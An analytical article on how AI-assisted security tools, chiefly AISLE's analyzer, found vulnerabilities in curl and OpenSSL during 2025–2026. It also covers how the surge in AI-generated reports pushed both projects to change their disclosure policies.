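AISLE says curl's maintainers began using its analyzer in February. In June, curl 8.21.0 fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for one release, and SecurityWeek reported that AISLE had found six of them. One had been in curl since March 2001. If an application changed its client certificate, which identifies it to a server, libcurl might still reuse a connection it had opened with the old one. AISLE credits all six reports to Rogers, who joined the company after sending curl his ZeroPath lists.

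AISLE (2026) adds that curl fixed three of the six with patches that AISLE's platform had generated. If so, those patches were an exception to Stenberg's complaint in February that AI tools' patches were never good.

### Twenty-nine reports in August

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to give its maintainers a rest. When it reopened in August, the flood they had feared didn't come. Stenberg's weekly letters from that month record seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, and a "rather low" number after that. On 24 August, he posted that only three CVEs were pending for the next release. Codex Security had nothing to report, and neither did Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. In May, Mythos had found one Low-severity vulnerability in curl and about twenty other bugs.

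AISLE then ran its own system on curl, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). The next day, Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29", where the 29 were reports that curl hadn't finished checking. On 2 September, he announced the advisories for curl 8.22.0, which covered ten vulnerabilities. Six were AISLE's, all rated Low. In one of the six, libcurl could reuse a connection after the application had changed its settings for which certificates to trust. curl credits Fort with finding that flaw and Stenberg with fixing it.

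Fort summed up the result as "six to zero". Stenberg had published the other tools' result before anyone knew AISLE's, which strengthens the comparison. The test also used real code, and curl's own team judged the results. But nobody has published how much computing time or expert attention each tool received, and AISLE's specialists were running a system they had built. The result is good evidence that curl still contained flaws the other tools had missed, but weaker evidence that AISLE's system would beat them under equal conditions.

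### What happened to the other 23

AISLE's customer story says that curl assigned CVEs to six of the 29 issues within a few days, "with the rest deemed valid, low-level bugs", but also says that one was a false positive. That would leave 22 ordinary bugs.

Stenberg's account doesn't fit this. In his weekly letter of 5 September 2026, he wrote that curl had paused its assessments a few days before the release and was only now returning to an "extensive queue". Most of the queue came from AISLE, and the team already knew some of its issues were real vulnerabilities. So curl can't have settled all 29 within a few days, unless the queue consisted of other reports AISLE had sent in the meantime.

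The number 23 is doubtful too. Fort writes that AISLE reported three of the six flaws on 24 August, two on the 26th and one on the 27th. Stenberg posted his count of 29 on the 25th. Either AISLE had already sent all the findings in a batch and formally filed some of them later, or three of the six CVEs came from reports that weren't among the 29.

curl's public vulnerability records don't settle the matter, because they cover only the flaws that received a CVE. Neither side seems to have published a list of the 29 with a verdict on each. The likeliest outcome is that some of the remaining reports became CVEs in October. AISLE's post about the October release, which Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, linked to, has the title *One AISLE curl Audit Produced 24 CVEs. 18 Ship Today*. The other six are presumably September's, so AISLE seems to have come to regard the August reports as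 the start of the same audit. If so, its customer story undersold its own work by describing the remaining reports as low-level bugs. The claim of a single false positive rests on AISLE's word alone.

### The October release

AISLE says Stenberg requested the audit. curl 8.23.0, released on 14 October, fixed 24 vulnerabilities, 18 of them found by AISLE. That brought AISLE's total to 35, more than any other group or person had found in curl. Stenberg published the audit report on curl's website as the project's fifth official external audit.

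The count is little guide to how dangerous the flaws were. The release also fixed curl's first High-severity vulnerability since 2023, and curl had moved the release forward because of it. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that flaw a week before the release without naming its finder.

In his post on the audit, Stenberg wrote that curl had "nothing but positive experiences" of working with AISLE, and he praised its many "detailed and accurate findings" and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. This is stronger evidence than the OpenSSL officials' statements, which appeared only in AISLE's publicity, because Stenberg published his praise on his own blog after a year of handling the reports. He also doesn't flatter AI companies. In May he had called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing", although he thanked Anthropic for the scan. But he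 had reason to be generous to AISLE, which was giving his project a great deal of help. AISLE has since reused his words in its customer story.

### How AISLE's reports differed from slop

In his FOSDEM talk in February, Stenberg had attributed the difference to people more than to AI, according to Brockmeier. He said someone who asks an AI tool for a security problem without verifying the answer gets "really stupid things", but a clever person with a good tool "can do really good stuff". He thought a person still had to decide whether each discovery was real and important.

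Rogers's record fits this explanation, because he sent curl useful findings with ZeroPath and later with AISLE's system. AISLE says its staff's review rarely changes a report, which fits less well. Stenberg credits AISLE's "skilled humans" with more than that. He may be thinking of their work after a report arrives, when they answer questions and help with the fix. He could see that work, but not how much they had corrected before sending the report.

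Later events suggest that the quality of the tool mattered at least as much. On 5 November 2026, OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, sent curl an automated e-mail listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 were real problems and only one was completely wrong. A year earlier, most of the reports in an automated batch would probably have been slop.

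The scanner was much worse at judging what counted as a vulnerability. curl accepted five of its 45 findings (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of AISLE's 29 reports in August, curl had accepted about 21% by early September and still had more to assess. The gap between the two rates may be smaller than it looks, since curl had raised its threshold for Low-severity vulnerabilities by November.

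AISLE also stood out for its direct contact with the curl team. Unlike the sender of the invented HTTP/3 flaw, Fort and Rogers used their own names and worked with the team for months. After the first lists in October 2025, Stenberg was already talking with both of them about how curl might use their tools regularly.

AISLE also helped with repairs, and by October 2026 its employees had written several dozen changes to curl's code. Curl's maintainers still did much of the work, and Stenberg himself fixed at least some of the problems AISLE found.

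Money doesn't explain the difference, because AISLE collected the same bounties that Stenberg blamed for attracting slop. Fort mentions, in a passage that AISLE reprinted, that curl paid for some of its findings. AISLE kept reporting after the bounty ended, but each CVE also helped to advertise its product. The difference was that AISLE profited only if its findings were real, while someone sending slop could hope that a project would pay by mistake.

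AISLE's reports still took up the curl team's time. In September 2025, Stenberg wrote that assessing a report could take anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people. In his slides from October 2026, he added that better reports take longer. The team's work on a false report ends when it rejects the report, but a real vulnerability also needs a fix, a severity rating and a public advisory. Stenberg had estimated 1.5 to 12 hours for each report in 2025. At that rate, AISLE's 29 reports, which arrived within days of each other just before a release, would have taken 44 to 348 hours to assess.

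## AISLE's analyzer in OpenSSL's code review, and its later reports

Within three weeks of the January release, OpenSSL's maintainers were using AISLE's analyzer. Fort wrote in February that it was running on OpenSSL's pull requests, checking proposed changes for security flaws before the maintainers merge them.

### Calling the analyzer on a pull request

OpenSSL's developers discuss each pull request in a public thread on GitHub, which hosts the code. A maintainer calls the analyzer by mentioning @aisle-analyzer in a comment. According to AISLE, it replies within minutes with a list of findings and their severity, then posts a separate comment on each one, explaining the cause and suggesting a fix. It runs only when someone tags it, so it doesn't add to the unrequested reports that maintainers had complained about. On another page, however, AISLE writes that the analyzer reviews OpenSSL's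 pull requests "as they open", which would mean it no longer needs to be tagged.

One of AISLE's examples is OpenSSL pull request 24551, which lets servers use a standard set of parameters for key exchange in TLS 1.2. The analyzer reported one possible medium-severity issue, in which the server could skip a compatibility check when choosing a cipher if the cipher also relied on a key that both sides already shared. In another example, Stenberg asked the analyzer about a change to curl, and it found no issues. Its reply included a reminder that it "supplements but does not replace security review".

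The maintainers treat the analyzer's suggestions much like a colleague's, taking them seriously without simply accepting them. AISLE's customer page about OpenSSL reproduces two of their comments. In one, Caswell discusses a proposed fix that involves testing against a known good version of some code. In the other, Mráz calls a recommendation valid but considers an alternative. AISLE chose the examples, though, and neither shows a maintainer rejecting a finding as wrong.

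### Six findings on a new encryption mode

Fort's most detailed example is a pull request that added a new method of authenticated encryption, the same kind as OCB. Mráz ran the analyzer on it, and it flagged six potential issues. Fort describes two. The code didn't check a buffer's size, so it could write past the end, and it inconsistently applied a setting that lets people build OpenSSL without certain features.

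One member of the OpenSSL team replied, "I'm impressed by this catch!" Another thought one finding revealed a pattern worth extending to all of OpenSSL's authenticated encryption methods. Fort doesn't say which findings these replies were about, describe the other four findings or report what happened to any of the six. The replies therefore show that the maintainers valued at least one finding, but the other five could have been anything from real flaws to false alarms.

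If the second reply led to a review of OpenSSL's other encryption methods, the review did not catch a missing length check in AES-GCM-SIV, one of the existing methods. Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology found the problem and wrote the fix, which OpenSSL adopted in November.

### Flaws caught before release

AISLE was already finding flaws in unreleased code in 2025, before OpenSSL adopted the analyzer. AISLE's blog post on the January release doesn't describe any of the six such findings it counts. On LessWrong, AISLE listed four, each with the number of its pull request:

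- **28300:** a double-free in the code for OCSP, a protocol for checking whether a certificate has been revoked.
- **29707:** a use-after-free and double-free in RSA encryption. OpenSSL didn't properly copy an optional label, so freeing the copy could also free memory that the original still needed.
- **29395:** a crash in functions that send or receive several network messages at once, when an application used an older kind of callback.
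- **29397:** a command that didn't always set proper permissions on private key files, which could let other users of the same machine read them.

In a double-free, a program releases the same block of memory twice. By the second time, another part of the program may be using the block, so the mistake can corrupt data, crash the program or, at worst, help an attacker run code.

Anyone can look up these four on GitHub, but AISLE's post includes the other two only in its total. The claim that the code never shipped is more convincing for some of the four than for others. AISLE repeats it specifically for the OCSP flaw, but the command in the fourth case, `openssl req`, is decades old, so that mistake may have been in earlier releases.

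Catching one OCSP bug early did not guarantee that the rest of the OCSP code was free of bugs. In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) disclosed another double-free in OCSP checking, this time in released software. It affected only versions 3.6 and 4.0, so the faulty code was fairly new and may have belonged to the same feature as the earlier bug. Wang Kenaz of the University of Illinois reported it on 17 March, nine days before AISLE's Guido Vranken did. In August, OpenSSL (2026) disclosed a memory leak in OCSP checking.

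### In-kind support and the customer page

The OpenSSL Foundation lists AISLE among its in-kind supporters, which provide goods or services instead of money. Others include Black Duck, which provides the code scanner Coverity, and IBM, which provides test systems. The Foundation writes that AISLE's analyzer "assists with identifying and fixing security vulnerabilities" in the library. Unlike the January praise, this brief description appears on the Foundation's own website.

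The listing probably appeared between 27 January and mid-February. Fort mentioned it in his February article, but AISLE didn't mention it in either of its January posts, where it would have fit naturally.

On AISLE's customer page, Mráz and Caswell endorse the product itself, which they did not do in their January statements. The page must date from April or later, because its count includes flaws from that month. Mráz says AISLE "works like a very fast colleague who spots vulnerabilities" and helps to keep the library secure. Caswell says that using it has "increased our confidence in the security of the code we ship".

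This adds some weight to the January praise, because reading an analyzer's comments takes more time than thanking a company, and the Foundation has only seven engineers, by AISLE's count. If the comments had usually been wrong, the maintainers could have stopped asking for them. How often they ask would be better evidence than another quotation, but the customer page doesn't give a figure.

The relationship also makes both officials less independent as witnesses. AISLE calls the Foundation a customer, but the Foundation gets the analyzer as a donation, so it never had to decide whether the tool was worth paying for. AISLE's *SHIP WITH CONFIDENCE* names OpenSSL while offering a version for $199 a month, which covers about 50 scans at roughly $4 each. The Foundation's largest supporters commit at least $100,000, so a gift worth a few thousand dollars a year is unlikely to have bought anyone's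 praise, though OpenSSL's use may cost more than the standard plan. Goodwill is probably a stronger influence, since the maintainers also want AISLE to keep reporting flaws privately and helping with fixes.

On its customer page, AISLE writes that OpenSSL now fixes problems faster without hiring more people, but it gives no times from before and after. The claim fits poorly with OpenSSL's published dates. The twelve January flaws took a median of about six weeks from report to release. In April, the three flaws that AISLE had reported first had taken 89 to 91 days. AISLE may mean problems in pull requests, which OpenSSL can fix without waiting for a release.

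### Five of seven in April

On 7 April, OpenSSL (2026) published seven flaws, one rated Moderate and six Low. It credited AISLE's staff with reporting five of the Low flaws, three of which they were the first to report.

| CVE | Where the flaw was | First report | AISLE's report | Author of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28386 | AES-CFB encryption on some Intel-type processors | 6 January | 6 January | Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout (AISLE) |
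| CVE-2026-28387 | DANE, a way of checking a server's certificate through DNS | 8 January | 8 January | Viktor Dukhovni and Alexandr Nedvedicky |
| CVE-2026-28388 | Lists of revoked certificates | 8 January | 8 January | Igor Morgenstern (AISLE) |
| CVE-2026-28389 | Encrypted CMS messages using key agreement | 13 February | 30 March | Neil Horman |
| CVE-2026-28390 | Encrypted CMS messages using RSA | 26 March | 30 March | Neil Horman |

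Nathan Sportsman of the security company Praetorian reported the first of the two CMS flaws 45 days before AISLE did, and others reported it in between. AISLE's post on the release nevertheless describes the other reports of both flaws as simultaneous. As far as anyone knows, AISLE found the flaws independently, but OpenSSL would have learned of them without its help.

AISLE's claims about fixes are better supported. Fort writes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that OpenSSL had accepted AISLE's fixes for ten of its 20 CVEs. OpenSSL's credits also add up to ten (three in the autumn, five in January and two in April) if the two fixes credited jointly to AISLE and OpenSSL developers count in full.

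### The flaw that Anthropic also found

Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported the AES-CFB flaw on 10 March, 63 days after AISLE did. The faulty code handled data that didn't fill a complete 16-byte block, and could read up to 15 bytes past the end of the input. This caused a crash only if the input ended exactly at the edge of a memory page and the next page was unavailable. The flaw affected only version 3.6, and TLS doesn't use AES-CFB. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low, although Fort notes that it has a CVSS score of 9.1 in the US government's vulnerability database.

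Fort took the overlap as support for his view that a carefully built system matters more than the model inside it. AISLE combines several models, and he thought Gaynor had probably used Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. He admitted that one shared discovery couldn't prove much. In its other post, AISLE was less cautious. It compared the five flaws it had found with Anthropic's one and concluded that systems like its own find more than the most powerful models, at a fraction of the cost. It also understated its lead on the shared flaw, describing Gaynor's report as simultaneous and crediting Gaynor with a fix that OpenSSL attributes to AISLE.

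The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because AISLE had been searching OpenSSL since August 2025 and neither post establishes when Anthropic started or how much effort it spent. Two months later, the same comparison favored Anthropic, with OpenSSL crediting Gaynor with seven of the flaws it published in June and AISLE with two. Thai Duong, who had worked with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, reported the most serious of the June flaws, which was rated High.

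### Flaws next to the ones AISLE had reported

Several of the June flaws were close to code that AISLE had already examined. In January, Mráz had fixed the Moderate flaw in PKCS#12 files by rejecting any key length outside 1 to 64 bytes. That stopped the overflow but still allowed a one-byte key, which has only 256 possible values. An attacker who didn't know the password could forge a file that OpenSSL had a 1 in 256 chance of accepting. Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat reported this on 2 March, and Gaynor did in April. AISLE had claimed that its analyzer recommended the January fix; if so, the recommendation had the same gap.

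The CMS code had a similar problem. The High-severity flaw AISLE reported there involved an initialization vector that was too long. In June, OpenSSL fixed a Moderate-severity flaw in the same code that let an attacker shorten the authentication tag of an AuthEnvelopedData message to one byte and try values until OpenSSL accepted a modified message. Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada was the first of four people to report it.

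In both places, OpenSSL trusted a length supplied by an outsider. AISLE reported the excessive lengths, which overflow memory, and other people reported the short ones, which weaken the cryptography without causing a crash. AISLE's system could also find flaws that weaken cryptography without a crash, since its OCB finding was one. But Gaynor found a worse flaw in OCB, rated Moderate. If a program used one discouraged function, OpenSSL ignored the initialization vector, so every message under the same key started from the same state. That flaw dated from version 3.0, released in 2021, so it was already there when AISLE reported its OCB finding in December 2025.

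### AISLE's smaller share after April

AISLE's two credits in June were for the OCSP double-free that Kenaz had reported first and for another OCSP flaw, which could crash a program that used two optional settings together. Only Joshua Rogers reported the second flaw, and he shared credit for the fix with Daniel Kubec of OpenSSL.

The table shows how AISLE's share changed. From August onwards, it covers only flaws that affected version 3.5, as listed in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*.

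| Published in 2026 | Flaws | Credited to AISLE | Reported first by AISLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| April | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| June | At least 17 | 2 | 1 |
| August | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 13 | 1 | Probably 0 |
| November | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The September flaw could make a server access memory past the end of an array when an application changed its settings during a connection. OpenSSL lists AISLE's Luigino Camastra third among the finders, after Filipe Casal (of the security firm Trail of Bits) and Brandon Luo. In the June advisory, OpenSSL listed finders in the order they had reported, so Camastra was probably the third to report this flaw.

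Trail of Bits is credited on nine of the 31 flaws from August to November, and the researcher Bhabani Sankar Das on seven. Laurent Gaffie found the only one rated High. Anthropic's run of discoveries in June didn't last either, as it isn't credited with any of the 31.

AISLE had sent 18 of its 23 credited reports by 8 January, before OpenSSL's officials praised it. AISLE was clearly the first to report only one of the other five, Rogers's June finding. On its pages, AISLE still advertises "20 of 23" CVEs, a count that stops in April.

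The decline was partly due to competition, since several people were now finding the same flaws. AISLE was also working on other software. It did a large audit of curl and, in September, announced 16 CVEs in the network analysis program Wireshark. The later flaws were also often in different code. Eleven of the 31 were in OpenSSL's support for QUIC, the protocol underneath HTTP/3, while only one of AISLE's credited flaws had involved QUIC. Many of the eleven let an attacker use up a server's memory or processing time.

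The analyzer's work on pull requests can't explain the decline, because it checks new changes, and most of these flaws were in code that OpenSSL had released before adopting the analyzer. The later flaws also don't show that the analyzer failed as a reviewer. A fair test would take the flaws that entered OpenSSL after February 2026 and separate them by whether anyone had called the analyzer on the pull request that introduced them.

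## The rise in reports during 2026 and the new rules at OpenSSL and curl

OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025, and as many as 70 a month by October 2026. Matt Caswell, who had thanked AISLE in January, published both figures on 2 October in an opinion article, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (Caswell, 2026). He added that OpenSSL had received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in the previous twelve months, and that 43 of them, about one in ten, had led to a published CVE.

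### The 360 reports that led to no CVE

That leaves about 360 reports that somebody had to read, understand, try to reproduce and answer. Caswell doesn't break the number down, but he mentions that a report may describe something already understood, be correct but matter little in practice, or be wrong, so the 360 are not a count of AI slop. Some were probably duplicates of real flaws. One Low-severity flaw that OpenSSL published in April had eight finders, so seven of their reports could be among the 360, depending on how OpenSSL counts.

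The 43 looks low, because OpenSSL published about 60 CVEs between January and September 2026. Caswell may have stopped counting before the latest releases. With 60 CVEs, the share would be about 15%, so most reports led to no CVE with either count. The share could rise, since some of the newest reports were presumably still waiting for a decision.

Caswell argues that a report of a harmless bug takes about as much expert attention as a report of a real vulnerability, and sometimes more. An engineer can confirm a vulnerability with one working attack, but ruling one out means considering every way an application might reach the faulty code. OpenSSL had to do some of this work before rating AISLE's OCB finding Low, establishing that its general encryption interface never triggered the mistake and that TLS didn't use OCB. If no program could have triggered the mistake, OpenSSL would have done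 the same work and published nothing.

Caswell doesn't say how long each report takes. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that a curl report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work. At that rate, 360 reports would take 540 to 4,320 hours, or between a third of a year and two and a half years of one engineer's working time. This is a rough estimate for OpenSSL, because its code and team differ from curl's.

These figures cover everyone who wrote to OpenSSL, so they can't show how many of AISLE's reports OpenSSL rejected. OpenSSL credits AISLE with reporting 19 flaws since October 2025, less than 5% of the 400 reports. AISLE had sent most of its credited reports by early January, so most of the later rise probably came from other people. But AISLE's share was large at the start. In December 2025 it sent eight reports that led to CVEs, and OpenSSL received an average of about nine messages a month that year.

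OpenSSL's developers were due to discuss the reports at the project's conference in October. Mráz (2026) was scheduled to speak on the 14th about the security process, including the impact of AI-generated reports. Norbert Pócs was scheduled to speak the next day about report statistics and faster handling, in a talk titled "Re: [URGENT] Eight Critical 0-Day Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL" (OpenSSL Conference, 2026). The title is presumably a joke about the e-mails he receives, since OpenSSL hardly ever rates a flaw Critical. OpenSSL doesn't seem to have published slides or recordings of either talk, so Caswell's article is the best public source on the volume of reports.

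### The rules of June 2026

OpenSSL changed its security policy twice in 2026. Mráz recorded the first set of changes on 17 June.

One change was a request to send a separate e-mail for each issue, so that a maintainer can assign, reject or publish each one independently. Reporters now have to separate the issues themselves, which they can often do with a script. When curl's Stenberg received 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner in a single package in November, he needed some scripting and "lots of manual fiddling" to turn them into individual issues. The rule could account for some of the rise to 70 reports a month, because a list that once arrived as one message may now arrive as eight. However, Caswell's figure for 2025 was already a count of "separate" reports.

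OpenSSL also clarified its threat model, the list of attacks it doesn't promise to resist. The list includes attacks that only crash its command-line tool, and attacks that depend on an application misusing a function never meant to handle an attacker's data. OpenSSL issues no CVEs for these attacks, even if it has for similar ones in the past, so reporters can't rely on old advisories to argue for one. An excluded flaw may still matter to a particular product, but its makers will get no CVE to alert them.

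The third change concerned Low flaws, which OpenSSL could until June fix in public without releasing new versions. Now it would normally keep them private until the next release, as it did with Moderate flaws. It allowed an exception for theoretical flaws that needed extensive redesign. The change would prevent a repeat of the confusion in March, when OpenSSL announced a Low flaw before any fixed version existed. But it meant that OpenSSL had to keep many more fixes secret, because most of its flaws are Low. Of the 14 flaws fixed in the 29 September release, 12 were Low, according to the SIOS Security Blog, a Japanese-language blog on open-source vulnerabilities.

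### OpenSSL's return to public fixes

By late October, OpenSSL had reversed the rule on Low flaws. Its developers now fix these flaws in the public code, label each fix with the flaw's CVE number, and announce the flaws in a weekly summary on the OpenSSL mailing list. OpenSSL includes the fixes in its next scheduled releases and gives the release date in the advisory. If OpenSSL later decides that a flaw was Moderate or worse, it will publish new versions as soon as possible.

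OpenSSL doesn't explain why it reversed the policy, but the number of reports is probably the reason. A public fix doesn't need a private copy of the code or secret correspondence, and any developer can review it. Other finders can also see that OpenSSL has dealt with the flaw, which should reduce duplicates. OpenSSL (2026) disclosed one flaw in August, 49 days after Ying Dong reported it on 7 July. It had kept the flaw private even though Bhabani Sankar Das also reported it on 9 July.

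OpenSSL's weekly summaries began in November. It announced five Low-severity flaws on the 10th, three on the 17th and four on the 24th, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026), a Japanese news article. The fixed versions were due on 1 December, so an attacker who read the first summary had three weeks to study its five flaws before most users could install a fix.

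The four flaws in the last summary were of little use to such an attacker, because they could only crash a program or use up its memory or processing time. One was in code that checks lists of revoked certificates, where a malicious message of a few hundred kilobytes could keep one processor core busy for tens of seconds, but only if the application had switched on a check that is off by default.

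Another of the four existed because OpenSSL's September fix for a similar flaw was incomplete. The original flaw let an attacker using QUIC make OpenSSL set aside about 400 megabytes of memory by never acknowledging certain messages. The fix didn't cover repeated copies of the same message. OpenSSL had released it under the June rule, which normally kept Low flaws private. If OpenSSL developed the fix in private, fewer people had a chance to catch the gap before its release.

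The old problem of missing versions came back too. On 17 November, CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, published a notice based on that day's summary. *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026) listed all versions before 3.5.10, 4.0.4 and 4.1.1 as affected, two weeks before any of them existed. The release date in the advisory helps people who read it, but a scanner may still raise an alert.

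On 1 December, OpenSSL released version 4.1.1 with fixes for 13 Low and three Moderate flaws, as Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. The three Moderate flaws weren't in the November summaries. One let an attacker without a login exhaust a server's memory during the TLS handshake, even in the default configuration. There was much more reason to keep that flaw secret than most of the Low ones, so the new dividing line worked reasonably well in its first round.

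It depends on OpenSSL rating flaws accurately, however. OpenSSL had rated all seven flaws Low, but the SIOS Security Blog, in a headline about the summaries of 17 and 24 November, labelled two "Important", three "Moderate" and two "Low". The headline doesn't name the source of its labels, and OpenSSL has good reasons to distrust outside scores. Still, anyone who agrees with the higher ratings will think OpenSSL published the fixes for five of the seven too early.

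### The ten Low flaws of January under the new rule

Under the new rules, OpenSSL would have kept the High and Moderate flaws among AISLE's January findings private and fixed the ten Low ones in public. It actually wrote seven of the Low fixes in private, most of them between 7 and 12 January. Under the new rules, it would have announced those seven in its summaries over the following week or two. Users would probably still have received all the fixes on 27 January, because the High flaw would still have required new versions.

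Under the rule, OpenSSL's developers would have had to keep only two fixes private instead of nine, and distributors could have taken the rest from the public code. The rule would have saved little programming, because the developers would still have had to adapt each fix to as many as seven versions of the library. Attackers would also have had a labelled list of flaws one or two weeks before OpenSSL released new versions for users to install.

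Little would have changed for three of the ten, because their fixes were almost certainly public before the release. Those fixes had no CVE numbers. Under the present rule, OpenSSL adds a CVE number when it knows that it is fixing a vulnerability, which makes the fix easier for both distributors and attackers to notice. It couldn't have added one for the flaw in PKCS#12 names, because Pócs's fix seems to predate AISLE's report.

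OpenSSL rated that flaw Low because an attacker could only write a single zero byte in front of a buffer. A contributor to the security mailing list oss-sec disputed the rating, replying that attackers had exploited one-byte errors before. Nobody is known to have exploited this one. Still, if the contributor was right, a public fix would have drawn attention to a dangerous flaw, and OpenSSL would have had to rush out new versions.

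### OpenSSL's policy on AI-assisted code

In June 2026, OpenSSL also adopted a policy on code written with AI. It applies to proposed changes, including patches that accompany a vulnerability report, but not to the report. OpenSSL's security policy doesn't ask reporters to disclose their use of AI, although curl had asked for this in 2025 and Django still did in the summer of 2026.

Anyone who uses AI for a non-trivial part of a contribution must declare it in the description of the change and sign a new contributor agreement. The old agreement assumed that the contributor was the author and could license the work. OpenSSL explains that in most countries only a human author can hold copyright, so a contributor may have no rights in AI-written code and therefore nothing to license. The new agreement lets contributors say so and requires them to confirm that they have reviewed and understood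 the AI's output.

The last requirement addresses the maintainers' oldest complaint about AI slop, that senders couldn't explain what they had sent. It also affects AISLE's offer of patches, since a company that sends AI-written fixes now needs the new corporate agreement and a person who understands each fix. Some of the short fixes that OpenSSL took from AISLE in January might count as trivial.

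When OpenSSL announced the policy on its website, it wrote that AI models "have discovered many of the recent vulnerabilities" fixed in its library. This acknowledges AI's role more clearly than Mráz and Caswell did in January, when they praised AISLE without mentioning AI. But OpenSSL didn't name AISLE or any other finder, and by June it had also credited flaws to people working with Anthropic's models, so the remark supports AISLE's account only in general terms.

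### Fewer false reports and more work at curl

curl closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 because of AI slop. In October, Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring. Over the previous few months, curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports, and he could tell from the language and length that every one had involved AI. Most were accurate. Many also came with working steps to trigger the problem, which used to be the hardest part for a reporter to produce and now took "a prompt or two".

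The number of reports rose as their quality improved. In April, Stenberg estimated that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by mid-October curl had already fixed 58 in four releases. When he asked other projects on the social network Mastodon, people from more than 25 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend.

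curl's worst week came in October 2026. It received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, compared with three or four a week in September 2025. At that rate, curl got as many reports in a week as OpenSSL did in each of its busiest months. Stenberg spent most of the week answering, fixing and dismissing them, and 13 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting to be published.

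Stenberg's rates show how the reports had changed:

| Period | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 5% | No figure |
| April 2026 | 15–16% | "Significantly higher" than before |
| 2026 before November | Above 11% | About 43% |
| Anthropic's 45 findings, November 2026 | 11% | 80% |

If the April rate of confirmed vulnerabilities held for most of the year, nearly 60% of curl's reports in 2026 described a real vulnerability or bug, and the other 40% or so described neither. At ten reports a day, curl's maintainers still wasted many hours on that 40%, even if few of those reports were made up like the one about the HTTP/3 flaw.

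Anthropic's findings had a lower vulnerability rate than the year's average, partly because curl had become stricter. Four of the findings were not bugs, and one of those was dangerous because the AI system that wrote it had the issue backwards and recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has ever run into. If curl keeps getting such trivial findings, he may reconsider taking part in the programme.

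Duplicate reports added to the work. People who run similar tools on the same code get similar answers, and Stenberg noticed pairs of reports that matched in more detail than two human authors could have managed. He also said that when curl publishes a batch of fixes, people immediately give the fixes to their AI tools to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair, so each release brings new reports.

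Not all maintainers would agree that slop has gone. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reported on a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects suffered most from slop and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. Both accounts may be right, because slop includes code as well as reports. In his October letter describing the flood of reports, Stenberg also complained about AI-assisted pull requests whose authors didn't seem to understand them. curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

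### curl's public reports

On 20 October, Stenberg announced that curl would handle Low and Medium vulnerabilities in public from the 26th. He explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the key maintainers were overloaded and that curl had to act "to survive". More than 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly turned out to be less than High severity, so the change affects nearly all of the work.

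curl goes further than OpenSSL, which still receives every report by private e-mail and keeps Moderate flaws secret.

| Rules | Low flaws | Moderate or Medium flaws | High and Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL from June 2026 | Private until the next release, with exceptions | Private until a release that combines several fixes | Private |
| OpenSSL by late October 2026 | Private report, public fix | Private until the next scheduled release | Private |
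| curl from 26 October 2026 | Public report and public fix | Public report and public fix | Private |

A reporter opens an issue in curl's public tracker on GitHub. A maintainer labels it for assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then replaces the label with a severity, or with "NONE" if the problem is just a bug (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Anyone who disagrees can argue for a new assessment. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks reporters to write briefly in their own words instead of pasting long explanations from an AI.

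Stenberg hopes the change will share the work among more people, who can help assess a report, write the advisory or spot a gap in a fix before the release. He doesn't expect it to reduce the work per report. Eleven of the real problems in Anthropic's findings were still unfixed on 18 November, and he invited readers to help.

Public reporting lets attackers read about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Stenberg calls this unfortunate and limits the practice to flaws that are "not terrible". He isn't worried that someone will publish a High flaw by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. Anthropic's findings fit that view, since curl lowered the one Medium rating to Low. But a reporter who follows an AI's rating without understanding it could rate a flaw too high or too low, and a public report can't be taken back.

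curl could save more time by ignoring Low flaws altogether, and its team discussed doing so. Stenberg rejected the idea because a reporter can appeal within the CVE system, and another organisation may then issue the CVE. The team had already met the problem from the other side in June, when Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, described the rare flaws that curl judges to be less than Low. curl is allowed to assign its own CVEs, but that doesn't give it the last word. It can only be stricter about what it accepts, which is what it did in November.

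### How much an embargo is still worth

OpenSSL and curl both gave up some secrecy to save labour. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the secrecy had already lost much of its value. Maintainers traditionally owed reporters a quick answer and a credit because reporters offered a rare insight and kept it private. Valsorda considers both contributions obsolete because anyone, including attackers, can now find the same flaws with an AI tool. Maintainers therefore learn little from a report that they couldn't learn themselves. The scarce skill is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that.

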